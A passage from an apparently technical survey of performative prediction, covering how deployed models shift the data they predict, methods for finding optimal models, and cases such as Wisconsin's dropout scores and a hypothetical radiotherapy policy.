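| Harm that the loss omits | Weaker students pass at a rate of 30% without forecasts and 25% under the stable model | No reliable effect; here the pass rate falls from 26% to 25% as the fit improves |

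Retraining reliably reduces only the poor fit, and only if the model's influence is not too strong. Retraining often does not by itself reduce sampling error. If the school uses 100 new records each time and discards the old ones, the model will keep fluctuating around 0.25 by about 0.04 in either direction.

If the loss leaves out a harm, a developer can try adding it. Miller and colleagues consider a penalty on undesirable features of the data, such as a high average default rate. They note that the penalty changes which model is optimal but not which models are stable. The penalty is the same for every model evaluated on a given set of records, so it doesn't affect which model retraining selects.

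Suppose the school adds 2 to the loss whenever a student with bad past marks fails. Half of all students have bad marks, and they fail at a rate of 0.7 + 0.2θ, so the penalty raises the performative risk by 0.7 + 0.2θ. The optimal θ drops from 0.333 to 0.167, and these students' pass rate under the optimal model rises from 23.3% to 26.7%. Retraining still leads to θ = 0.25, regardless of the size of the penalty.

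### Bounding the risk of an untried model

To close the gap between stable and optimal models, a developer has to learn something about how the data would change. Jagadeesan and colleagues start from a limit on that change. If the developer has deployed θ, the performative risk of an untried model θ′ is its loss on the existing data plus the effect of the shift it would cause. As in the earlier comparison of stable and optimal models, this effect is at most L_zε‖θ − θ′‖. Therefore

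DPR(θ, θ′) − L_zε‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ PR(θ′) ≤ DPR(θ, θ′) + L_zε‖θ − θ′‖

In the exam example, L_zε = 0.2 and the stable model's performative risk is 0.1875. The optimal model has a loss of 0.1944 on the stable model's records and is 0.083 away from it, so its risk must lie between 0.1778 and 0.2111. Because this range includes values below 0.1875, the records don't show that the optimal model is worse than the stable one, even though its loss on them is higher. The most extreme model, θ = 0.5, has a loss of 0.25 on these records and is 0.25 away, so its risk is at least 0.2. The school can therefore discard it without trying it on students. It can discard every model more than 0.2 away from the stable one for the same reason, which leaves the range from 0.05 to 0.45.

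A plain bandit method uses only the deployed model's score and needs a limit on how fast the performative risk itself can change. That limit is L_θ + L_zε, where L_θ is the most the loss can change when the model under evaluation moves by one unit. In the exam example, L_θ is 2, so the limit is 2.2 instead of 0.2. After the school deploys the stable model, the bandit bounds on the optimal model's risk are 0.004 and 0.371. No single deployment can rule out any other model this way, because the other model might always be better by the amount the limit allows.

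Further deployments rule out more models. Suppose there is no sampling error and the school next tries θ = 0.333. Its risk of 0.1833 is the lowest so far, and the school can now rule out the stable model and those close to it. The remaining models lie between 0.074 and 0.226 or between 0.274 and 0.4. If the school then tries θ = 0.15, it can rule out everything below 0.219. Almost all the remaining models are then between 0.274 and 0.4, around the true optimum.

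The method depends on knowing L_zε. Suppose the school believes ε is 0.05 when it is really 0.2. After deploying the stable model, it will discard every model above 0.3, including the optimal one, without deploying any of them. If the school assumed ε was zero, it would keep only the model that best fits the current records, as ordinary retraining does. Data from several deployments can expose an underestimate. If the school tries 0.25 and then 0.3, the pass rate of the stronger students rises by 0.01 for a change of 0.05 in the model, so ε must be at least 0.2. But the data can't establish an upper limit on ε, because an untried model might provoke a stronger reaction.

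### Eliminating models step by step

With finite samples, the losses on the existing data are themselves uncertain. Jagadeesan and colleagues handle this by working in phases of increasing precision. They begin with every model as a candidate and a tolerance τ of 1. Each phase has the following steps:

1. Choose a set of test models such that every remaining candidate is within a distance of τ/(L_zε) of at least one of them.
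2. Pick a test model at random and keep it deployed until the records are sufficient to estimate the loss of every candidate on its data to within τ. This takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/τ².
3. Compute a lower limit on each candidate's performative risk, and an upper limit on the lowest risk of any model, using all test models deployed in this phase.
4. Discard every candidate whose lower limit exceeds that upper limit by more than 2τ, which allows for the sampling errors.
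5. Drop any waiting test model that no longer has a candidate nearby. Return to step 2 until no test models are left, then halve τ and start the next phase.

With high probability, every model that survives a phase has a performative risk within 8τ of the lowest possible. The algorithm can deploy a test model already known to be poor if that model is close to candidates that might be good.

For the school, where θ is between 0 and 0.5, one test model in the middle covers the whole range until τ falls below 0.05. A bandit method that used the larger limit of 2.2 would need nine test models to cover the range at τ = 1/16. The difference grows quickly as parameters are added, because the number of models needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

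Performative regret measures the cost of the whole search. It is the sum, over all rounds, of the deployed model's performative risk minus the lowest performative risk of any model:

Reg(T) = Σ_t [PR(θ_t) − PR(θ_PO)]

Performative regret differs from the regret that Farina and Perdomo use to find stable mixtures. Theirs compares models on the data that the deployed models produced. A school that always uses the stable model has no regret in their sense, apart from sampling error, but its performative regret grows by 0.0042 every round, or by 4.2 over 1,000 rounds.

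Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the performative regret of their algorithm is at most

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (L_zε)^(d/(d+2))

The corresponding bound for a standard bandit method, the zooming algorithm, is

T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (L_θ + L_zε)^(d/(d+2))

Here d is the zooming dimension, which is at most the number of parameters and is smaller when few models are close to optimal. It can also be smaller for the new algorithm than for the bandit method.

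The new bound improves most on the bandit bound when people hardly react. At ε = 0, only its √T term remains, so the developer can cut the average regret per round to a tenth with 100 times as many rounds. With d = 10, the bandit bound requires a trillion times as many. When ε is above zero, the two bounds have the same exponent of T for the same d. With the exam example's constants and d = 10, the new bound is about a seventh of the bandit bound, but the developer still needs a trillion times as many rounds to cut average regret to a tenth. Performative feedback therefore doesn't remove the difficulty of searching a large space of models whose effects are strong and irregular.

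The advantage also requires enough data to estimate the losses of all candidate models accurately at once. For very flexible classes of models, this can take so much data that the plain bandit bound is better.

The bounds assume that the distribution map never changes, so a model discarded early never needs to be reconsidered. If the map drifts, a poor model may later become the best one. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies this case and replaces the single fixed comparison model with a sequence of models, each stable or optimal for the map at a given time.

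### When local search is enough

If the performative risk is convex, or bowl-shaped, the developer doesn't have to explore the whole range. It can start anywhere and keep moving downhill. The condition given earlier, that ρ is at most one half and the distribution map satisfies mixture dominance, follows from a more precise result by Miller and colleagues. Under mixture dominance, the curvature of the performative risk is at least

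γ − 2εβ

Changing the deployed model changes both arguments of DPR(θ, θ). The curvature in the evaluated model is at least γ, and mixture dominance ensures that the curvature in the deployed model isn't negative. The interaction between the two arguments counts twice and can subtract up to εβ each time, so the total curvature is at least γ − 2εβ. (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey gives this constant with β and γ exchanged, apparently by mistake.)

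In the exam example, γ = β = 2. When b is positive, ε = b and the formula gives 2 − 4b, which is exactly the curvature of the performative risk. At b = 0.2 it is 1.2. If b exceeds one half, the risk curves downward and the best model lies at the edge of the range. The condition can be too cautious for self-negating forecasts because it ignores the direction of the forecast's effect. At b = −0.6 it guarantees nothing, although the true curvature is 4.4.

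Miller and colleagues prove a stronger result for location-scale families, in which the deployed model shifts or stretches the data in proportion to its parameters. If the loss is also strongly convex in the data, a strong reaction to the model can add curvature to the performative risk. Suppose the data has a bell-shaped distribution centred at εθ and the loss is ½(z − θ)². The performative risk is then ½(ε − 1)²θ² plus a constant, which is convex for every ε. With ε = 3, however, each round of retraining triples θ and moves it further from the optimum at zero.

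Even when the performative risk is convex, the developer can't tell from the current data which change to the model would lower it. The slope of the performative risk is the sum of two parts. The first is the effect of changing the model while the data stay fixed, and the second is the effect of the data shifting in response to the model. The developer can estimate only the first from the current data. At the stable exam model, the first part is zero but the full slope is −0.1, so a slightly higher θ would reduce the loss after deployment.

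Derivative-free methods estimate this slope by deploying models on either side of the current one. If the school tries θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.3, it will find average losses of 0.194 and 0.184, which give a slope of −0.01/0.1 = −0.1. But individual losses vary so much that the school would need about 3,900 students under each model for the difference in losses to be twice its standard error. With d parameters, the number of samples needed to get within Δ of the lowest risk is proportional to d²/Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors.

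### Modelling the reaction

A developer can learn faster by assuming what form the reaction takes. If the school knows that the pass rate changes linearly with the forecast, it needs only two deployments. At θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.25, the stronger students pass at rates of 0.74 and 0.75. The rate rises by 0.01 when the forecast rises by 0.05, so b = 0.2, and the baseline gives μ = 0.2. The school can then compute the optimal model, 0.2/(1 − 0.4) = 0.333, before any student has seen that model's forecasts.

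Miller and colleagues turn this idea into a two-stage method for location families, in which every record is a baseline value plus a linear function of the deployed parameters. The developer first deploys randomly chosen models and estimates the linear function by least squares. It then deploys a model with all parameters at zero to collect baseline records. In the second stage, it shifts these records to simulate the data that any other model would produce, and picks the model with the lowest simulated risk. If the records have roughly as many dimensions as the model, this takes on the order of d/Δ samples. Ignoring constants, d = 10 and Δ = 0.01 give 1,000 samples, compared with a million for a derivative-free search.

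Their experiments with the simulated bank show a similar difference. When applicants reacted weakly, the two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. When applicants reacted strongly (ε = 100), the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, while the derivative-free method never reached a useful accuracy despite extensive tuning. But the simulated applicants react exactly as the two-stage method assumes, so the experiments don't show how well it would work with real applicants.

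Jagadeesan and colleagues also give an algorithm for location families. In each round, it computes a range of plausible linear reactions and deploys the model that would have the lowest risk under the most favourable of them. If the model's risk is higher than predicted, the new data narrows the range. Over T rounds, the regret grows in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors, even if the performative risk isn't convex.

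Other researchers model the people instead of the data. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes one approach in which researchers estimate what people gain and give up when they change their features, then derive the distribution map from these estimates.

A model of the reaction can be wrong. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, ask whether it can still help. In their protocol, the developer deploys randomly chosen models, fits a distribution map from an assumed family to the resulting records, and computes the model that would be optimal if the fitted map were correct. They prove that the resulting performative risk exceeds the lowest possible by at most

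2 × (misspecification error + statistical error)

The misspecification error is the largest gap between the true performative risk and the risk under the best map in the assumed family. Collecting more data doesn't reduce it. For a broad class of problems, the statistical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of records. This rate doesn't depend on how irregular the performative risk is.

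They illustrate the protocol with a coin whose chance of heads depends on a single forecast θ between 0 and 1. Suppose the true chance is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.2θ², but the developer assumes 0.5 + aθ. If the developer tries forecasts spread evenly over the range, the fitted a approaches 0.25 and the computed optimum is θ = 0.75. The performative risk of this forecast is 0.219, compared with 0.228 for the stable forecast and 0.2 for the true optimum, θ = 1. The developer therefore gets about a third of the possible improvement over the stable forecast, despite using the wrong map.

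The developer could easily miss the remaining error. Under the fitted map, a forecast of 0.75 produces heads 68.75% of the time, and this is exactly what happens after deployment. The match is a coincidence of these numbers, but any amount of data from this forecast would support the wrong map. The error shows up only in records from other forecasts. At a forecast of 1, for example, the fitted map gives a 75% chance of heads, but the true chance is 80%.

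The guarantee can be weak. Suppose 95% of people react as the developer assumes, 5% react arbitrarily, and losses lie between 0 and 1. Lin and Zrnic's bound then allows the misspecification to add up to 0.2 to the risk, which is more than the 0.067 difference between the best and worst models in the exam example.

### The cost of finding out

All these methods require the developer to deploy models that may be worse than the current one. When the school tried θ = 0.15 to eliminate the lower part of the range, its loss rose to 0.2035. If it gave each student a forecast from a random model between 0 and 0.5, the average loss would be 0.2, or 0.0125 higher than under the stable model. The optimal model lowers the loss by 0.0042 per student, so the school would need three later students to make up for each one in the experiment. The school could experiment on fewer students by comparing models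 that are further apart, because their effects are easier to distinguish, but those models include the most harmful ones. With θ = 0.5, the school tells a student with bad marks that the chance of passing is zero, and the true chance falls to 20%.

Regret measures only the deployer's loss. It also treats keeping a model for another week the same as releasing a new one, although a release usually takes more resources. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They see an advantage in how their bounds let a developer discard very poor models without trying them on anyone, and they call for further constraints on which models a developer may explore.

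The harm continues even after a successful search, because the optimal model gets its advantage by steering and permanently lowers the weaker students' pass rate to 23.3%. If the school had to keep that rate at 25% or above, it couldn't use any model above 0.25. Since the performative risk keeps falling up to 0.333, the best permitted model would be the stable one the school already has.

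## Measuring how much a prediction changes its outcome

A school that has always used the same model can't calculate the feedback coefficient b from its records, however many students they cover. Suppose it uses the stable exam model, which forecasts a 75% pass rate for students with good past marks, and 75% of them pass. In the example μ and b are both 0.2, but the school can observe only that μ + 0.25b = 0.25. The records would be the same if μ were 0.25 and b were 0, in which case the forecasts would be accurate but have no effect on the results. They would also be the same if μ were 0 and b were 1, in which case the forecasts would cause the whole difference between strong and weak students. The school could distinguish these cases by changing its forecast. If it raised the forecast to 83.3%, the pass rate would be 76.7% in the original example, 75% if b were 0, and 83.3% if b were 1.

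Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that this problem is general. They study outcome performativity, in which predictions affect outcomes but not features. The quantity they want is the average outcome for people with features x if someone set their forecast to ŷ:

m(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

The "do" means that we set the forecast to ŷ, rather than select people who happened to receive it. If the deployed model is a fixed function f of the features, everyone with features x receives the same forecast, f(x). A function of x alone that returns m(x, f(x)) then fits the records exactly as well as m does. Retraining changes the forecasts, so two rounds can reveal b, as shown earlier, but only if nothing else changes between them.

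If a developer predicts outcomes from features alone and ignores the effect of the forecasts, the predictions become less accurate when the deployed model changes. With linear feedback of strength b and squared loss, the extra loss is b² times the average squared difference between the old and new forecasts. If all forecasts change by 0.1, the extra loss is 0.0004 for b = 0.2 and 0.0064 for b = 0.8.

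### Predicting from predictions

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang propose that developers record every forecast and train a second model to predict the outcome from both the features and the forecast. They call this predicting from predictions. It works only if the forecast's effect on the outcome can be distinguished from the effect of the features.

The most direct way to measure a forecast's effect is to randomise it. Suppose the school tosses a coin for each student with good marks to decide whether to forecast a 70% or 80% chance of passing. Both groups contain the same kinds of students, so apart from chance, only the forecasts can make their results differ. If the groups pass at rates of 74% and 76% respectively, then b = 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. The school would need about 3,750 students in each group for this difference to be twice its standard error.

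Without further assumptions, the experiment supports conclusions only about forecasts that students had some chance of receiving. Some deployers already randomise their predictions for other reasons, such as protecting people's privacy by adding noise. But a bank that randomised its risk predictions would be assigning interest rates at random, and Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang note that lending regulation is an obstacle to this. Randomness in the decision that follows a forecast can serve the same purpose if people react only to the decision. Measurement error in the features, such as a test score that reflects ability imperfectly, can also serve this purpose if the developer knows how the error behaves.

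Even if forecasts aren't random, a developer may be able to measure their effect from their shape. Suppose the outcome is 2x + 0.5ŷ and the deployed model forecasts x + x². The recorded outcomes then follow 2.5x + 0.5x². A developer who knows that the direct effect of x is a straight line can attribute the 0.5x² to the forecasts, which means that each unit of forecast adds 0.5 to the outcome. Subtracting the forecasts' other contribution, 0.5x, from 2.5x leaves the direct effect, 2x. If the deployed model had forecast x, the outcomes would follow 2.5x and the developer could not separate the two effects. The deployed model must therefore be more complex than the direct relation between features and outcomes, a condition that Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang call overparameterisation.

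The developer can't confirm from the records that the direct effect is a straight line. If forecasts had no effect and the direct relation were 2.5x + 0.5x², the records would be the same and the developer would still calculate b = 0.5. Retraining can also remove the difference in shape that the method relies on. In this example, a flexible model with unlimited data halves the curved part of its forecasts in each round and approaches the stable forecast, 4x, which is also a straight line. The method therefore works best on data from a model that doesn't yet fit well.

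Discrete predictions provide another way to separate the effects, because people just above and just below a cutoff are nearly alike but receive different labels. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. Suppose a district flags students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 60% and gives them extra help. Of the students just below the cutoff, 66% graduate, compared with 60% of those just above it. If nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff, the flag raised graduation by six percentage points. With 500 students on each side, the standard error is about three points, so the district could barely distinguish this effect from zero.

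The comparison also applies only to students near the cutoff. To extend it to everyone, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang assume that the effects of the features and of the prediction add together. A flag would then help a student with a 10% chance of graduating exactly as much as one with a 59% chance, which seems unlikely.

The researchers tested all three approaches on US census data with an invented reaction to income predictions. When the deployed model was linear and had no randomness, the second model attributed the entire outcome to the forecasts and estimated the feedback coefficient as 1 + b instead of b. Under a new deployed model, it then predicted worse than a model trained without the forecasts. The failure disappeared when the researchers added even a little noise to the forecasts, let the deployed model use squared features, or rounded its forecasts. Errors still grew as the new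 model's forecasts moved further from the old ones, so the researchers recommend changing a deployed model gradually. They built the reaction to meet their assumptions, so the experiments show that the estimation works under those assumptions but don't test whether real people react this way.

The assumption that each person's outcome depends only on their own forecast fails for traffic. If a navigation service told one randomly chosen driver that a road was clear, traffic there would hardly change, but if it told every driver, the road would fill up. An experiment on individual drivers would therefore miss most of the effect of deploying a new model. Few public data sets allow even the simpler analysis that relies on this assumption, because they rarely include the forecasts people received.

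### What calibration adds

Calibration, the match between a model's forecasts and average outcomes, is not evidence of how much the model influences those outcomes. For example, the stable exam model is calibrated whether b is 0, 0.2 or 1.

Calibration does give a guarantee of stability, as Perdomo showed for yes-or-no outcomes. Let p be the deployed forecast and h an alternative, and take all averages over the data that p produced. If the errors y − p average out when weighted by p and when weighted by h, then

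E[(y − h)²] = E[(y − p)²] + E[(p − h)²]

The two conditions make the cross term, 2E[(y − p)(p − h)], zero, so the alternative can't have a lower loss on these data. If this holds for every alternative in some collection, the deployed forecast is performatively stable relative to that collection, though not necessarily optimal.

To reach optimality, *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) applies similar tests to a model of the reaction instead of to the forecasts. The model estimates the probability of an outcome for each combination of features and prediction. Suppose a student has a 70% chance of graduating if the district predicts that she will drop out, because she then gets help, and a 60% chance if it predicts that she will graduate. The district can use these same two probabilities to choose the best prediction for different losses. If the loss counts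 wrong predictions, it should predict graduation, which is wrong 40% of the time instead of 70%. If the loss counts dropouts, it should predict that she will drop out, because this lowers her chance of dropping out from 40% to 30%.

Kim and Perdomo call a model of this kind a performative omnipredictor if it leads to nearly optimal decisions for every loss in a chosen collection. They prove that one always exists for bounded losses, and that it can be much simpler than the true reaction. Their algorithm learns it from cases with randomly assigned predictions, using only standard supervised learning methods. Unlike the methods described earlier for finding optimal models, it doesn't assume that the reaction is weak, smooth or linear. But it works only if the set of possible predictions is limited and the features don't respond to the predictions, which excludes strategic classification. The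 district would also have to flag students at random for a time, so some would get help that others needed more.

### Performative power in online search

Outside education, the best-developed field measurements concern digital platforms. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change that it could cause in its users' data:

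P = max over f of (1/N) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here f ranges over the actions available to the firm, such as changes to its ranking algorithm, and N is the number of users. User u's data, such as her clicks, is z(u) under current conditions and would be z_f(u) if the firm took action f. The function dist measures the difference between the two.

Performative power, P, is a maximum over the available actions, so the effect of any one of them is a lower limit on it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner apply this to a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, who used observational data to estimate the effect of an advert's position. Showing an advert in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per display, a 21% increase on the second slot's 0.0233. Performative power in this market is therefore at least 0.0048.

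Ordinary click records have the same problem as the school's records. A search engine normally puts the result it predicts to be most relevant first, so the records don't show whether that result attracts clicks because of its relevance or its position. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) separated these effects with a browser extension called PowerMeter, which randomly rearranged search results in participants' browsers to imitate an update to the search algorithm. The researchers compared clicks under the different arrangements.

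Suppose a result gets 40 clicks per 100 searches in first place and 25 when the extension moves it to second place. The extension chooses the order at random, so relevance is the same on average in both positions, and the loss of 15 clicks is due to position. The researchers analysed tens of thousands of real clicks. Their case study was the European Commission's antitrust investigation into how Google treated its own comparison-shopping service, where the effect of position on traffic matters directly.

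The design measures a real service without requiring the search company to run the experiment, but people who install a research extension may not search like everyone else. Rearranging a few participants' pages also can't show what would happen if a search engine changed its ranking for everyone and websites adapted to it. The experiment therefore measures the immediate effect on clicks, not the whole distribution map.

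### Wisconsin's dropout scores

The Dropout Early Warning System, which Wisconsin's education department ran from 2012 to 2023, predicted whether middle-school students would graduate from high school on time. Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) describes how schools received a list of their students twice a year, with each student labeled green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk. The labels created the kind of cutoff that a regression discontinuity design needs.

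*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) is the first large-scale evaluation of this system's effect on graduation, based on nearly a decade of data. The scores sorted students accurately by risk. The system may also have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers could not reliably rule out that it had no positive effect.

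Farina and Perdomo cite the same research much more confidently, as showing a discontinuous jump in the chance of graduating. They write that students above the cutoff graduate far less often than those at or below it. If this were true of all students, it would contradict the finding that the scores sorted students accurately, because students above the cutoff have higher predicted chances of graduating. The claim can make sense only for students close to the cutoff, where the evidence for an effect is uncertain. Wisconsin is therefore a good example of how a system could produce a jump, whether or not it did so there.

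How schools used the labels may explain part of the uncertainty. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state never told schools how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what help students received. If the labels had little effect, either schools largely ignored them or the help didn't work, and each would need a different remedy. A small effect would also mean the predictions hardly changed the graduation records available for later retraining.

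Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also argue that the district could target help just as efficiently without individual predictions, using only information about students' surroundings, such as their schools and districts. The argument holds even if the predictions are very accurate and effective help exists, because inequality between those surroundings largely determines who drops out.

### Detecting drift that a model causes

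A developer may want to check whether a model's predictions affect outcomes at all before estimating the size of the effect. Standard drift detectors flag changes in the distribution of incoming data, but they do not distinguish changes the model caused from changes that would have happened anyway.

Suppose a bank's new model raises the predicted risk of half its applicants and leaves the other half unchanged. If defaults then rise from 10% to 12% in both halves, the cause is more likely to be a recession than the new predictions. If defaults rise only among applicants with higher predictions, the bank's pricing may be the cause. This comparison can still mislead, because the bank may have raised its predictions for applicants whose industries were about to decline. The bank could rule this out by varying its predictions at random.

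*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) introduced CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, a detector for model-caused drift. The evaluation included data streams in which model-caused drift occurred alongside other drift. The researchers created the drift themselves, either with a data generator or by adding changes to three existing data sets. They could therefore check the detector's alarms against the known drift, which is rarely possible in real deployments, but the evaluation doesn't show how often the detector would raise false alarms in practice. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention testing for the narrower case of outcome performativity. The method tests whether, for people with the same features, the probability of the outcome depends on the prediction they receive.

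### Confidence statements at a stable model

A developer who retrains on samples gets only an estimate of the stable model. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, show how uncertain this estimate is. Under conditions similar to those of the basic convergence theorem, the retrained model in each round is approximately normally distributed around the model that unlimited data would have given. Its variance includes the effects of sampling errors from all previous rounds, because each error affects the next deployment and so the next data set.

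In the exam example, each round passes on a fraction b of the previous error. If one round of sampling adds variance v, the total approaches

v(1 + b² + b⁴ + …) = v/(1 − b²)

This is 4% more than v when b = 0.2, but more than five times v when b = 0.9. Zhang, Hou and Zhang prove that, with large samples, no other well-behaved method has a smaller variance.

The retrained model may also not have reached the stable one yet. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) accounts for this by widening the confidence region by ρᵗB, the greatest distance that could remain after t rounds, where B is an upper limit on the starting distance. Suppose the school uses 10,000 records per round and starts at most 0.5 from the stable model. After three rounds, sampling error gives a 95% interval of about ±0.009 around the estimate. With ρ = 0.2, the remaining distance adds at most 0.2³ × 0.5 = 0.004,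 for a total of about ±0.013. If ρ were 0.9, the remaining distance could be as much as 0.36 after three rounds, and the school would need 46 rounds to reduce that limit to 0.004.

These calculations require an upper limit on ρ, and therefore on the sensitivity ε, but deployments alone can't establish that limit. If the school assumes ρ = 0.2 when ρ is really 0.9, it will report a narrow interval that may be far from the stable model.

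Zhang, Hou and Zhang also give confidence intervals for optimal models, based on an assumed family of distribution maps. The interval surrounds the model that would be optimal under the best-fitting map in the family. In the earlier coin example with the wrong map, that model was 0.75 and the true optimum was 1. More data would narrow the interval around 0.75.

Conformal prediction gives, for each case, a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The developer scores how unusual each held-out record is under the model and picks a threshold that about 90% of the scores fall at or below. The set for a new case contains every outcome whose score would also fall at or below that threshold. The guarantee holds if new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out records.

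In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) ask when such a guarantee can hold for a stable model that the developer has found only approximately. They measure sensitivity by L, the most that the probability of any event can change per unit change in the model. If the deployed model is within distance r of the stable one, and the developer collects the held-out records under the deployed model, coverage at the stable model is at most Lr below the target. With L = 0.4, r = 0.05 and a 90% target, coverage is at least 88%.

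If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the target coverage and informative sets in every case. The proof compares two populations. In one, the pass rate is 0.1 percentage points above the forecast, up to a maximum of 99.9%, and in the other it is 0.1 points below, down to a minimum of 0.1%. The stable forecasts are 99.9% and 0.1%, so an informative set should contain only "pass" in the first population and only "fail" in the second. Yet at any forecast, the two pass rates differ by at most 0.2 points, and for any fixed number of records, this gap can be made too small to detect.

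When L is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the number of records needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². At L = 0.5 that is four times as many records as without feedback, and at L = 0.9 it is 100 times as many. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's lending example, L is the effect of receiving a loan on the chance of repayment, multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any credit score. If a loan changes that chance by 0.2 and no band of scores 0.01 wide contains more than 3% of applicants, L is at most 0.2 × (0.03 / 0.01) = 0.6, and the bank needs at most about six times as many records. They tested their theory in simulations, including one based on credit-scoring data, where they could set the strength of the feedback. A real bank would have to estimate the effect of its loans without any repayment records for the applicants it rejected.

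## When new data confirms a harmful or mistaken model

A deployed model can do harm even when its predictions match what happens. Deployers commonly monitor a model by checking for this match, and may wrongly conclude from it that the model is harmless. A simple loan example shows how this can happen.

Suppose 10% of a bank's borrowers would default if the bank made no forecasts. The bank starts forecasting the default rate and setting its interest rates based on the forecast, and each percentage point of forecast risk adds half a point to the actual default rate. The default rate is then 0.10 + 0.5 × forecast, so the stable signal s is 0.10 and the feedback coefficient b is 0.5. The bank fits its first forecast to the old records and retrains after every round.

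| Round | Forecast | Actual default rate | Error in percentage points | Extra defaults per 1,000 borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% | 2.5 | 75 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.75% | 1.25 | 87.5 |
| Limit | 20% | 20% | 0 | 100 |

Each round of retraining halves the forecast's error and increases defaults. In the limit, the forecast correctly predicts that 20% of borrowers will default, but it causes half of those defaults. From then on, the records would look the same if 20% of borrowers had always been going to default, and the bank could attribute the earlier rise to a recession.

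The stable forecast is also poor by the bank's own measure. If the bank scores each borrower's outcome with the squared loss, a forecast f has a performative risk of 0.10 + 0.3f, so the optimal forecast is 0, with a risk of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for the stable forecast. A forecast of 0 is wrong by ten percentage points, but it causes no extra defaults, and rare defaults are easier to predict. Retraining would immediately replace it with 10%, the best fit to the resulting records.

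### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

Doctors can produce the same pattern when they use a prediction to decide whom to treat. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients to relieve their symptoms. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients who will probably live longest. It uses past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped.

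Suppose half of the centre's patients have slow-growing tumours and a 60% chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours and a 40% chance with radiotherapy but 25% without it. Withholding radiotherapy from the patients with fast-growing tumours lowers overall survival from 50% to 42.5%, or 75 fewer survivors per 1,000 patients.

Medical researchers often judge a model by its discrimination, or how well it ranks patients by risk. They usually measure this with the AUC (area under the curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. In the example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68 because the patients who lost their treatment already had the worse forecasts, and their additional deaths make those forecasts look more accurate.

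Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens. They consider a single yes-or-no feature x, such as fast or slow growth, which doctors previously ignored because they treated either everyone or no one. Under the new policy, doctors treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. Deployment doesn't change which patients arrive. Let p₁(x) be the probability of survival with treatment and p₀(x) the probability without it. The new policy harms the patients with feature x in either of two cases:

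- doctors used to treat them and now do not, and p₁(x) > p₀(x);
- doctors did not treat them before and now do, and p₁(x) < p₀(x).

If the treatment lowers no patient's chances, meaning p₁(x) ≥ p₀(x) for both values of x, the AUC is certain to stay the same or rise. Doctors who withdraw a generally beneficial treatment from the patients with the worse outlook therefore harm them without reducing the model's discrimination. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on the historical records, so more thorough validation on those records would not protect patients.

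The proof, which the paper's 2023 preprint gives in full, relies on the new policy changing the treatment of only one of the two groups. The AUC rises if the gap between the groups' outcomes widens and falls if it narrows. The gap can widen because the worse-off group gets worse or because the better-off group improves, so whether a change in the AUC reflects harm or benefit depends on what doctors did before.

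| Whom doctors now treat | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to survive | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to survive | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a heart attack | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a heart attack | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The researchers offer this as a way to look for harm after a hospital has deployed a model without a proper trial, not as a substitute for one. In simulations, they found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment had a moderate effect and was beneficial on average. They used no patient data, so they showed that the problem can arise under ordinary conditions but not how often it does. Doctors do use this type of policy. For example, they use the Manchester score for small-cell lung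 cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

### What calibration reveals

Calibration would have raised an alarm at the cancer centre. The model forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 25% survive once the centre acts on the forecast. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both on the historical data and after deployment only if, for each group of patients, doctors have not changed the treatment or the treatment makes no difference. If the forecast for a group equals its survival rate before deployment and also afterwards, the two rates must be the same. The difference between them is

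(π_f(x) − π₀(x)) × (p₁(x) − p₀(x))

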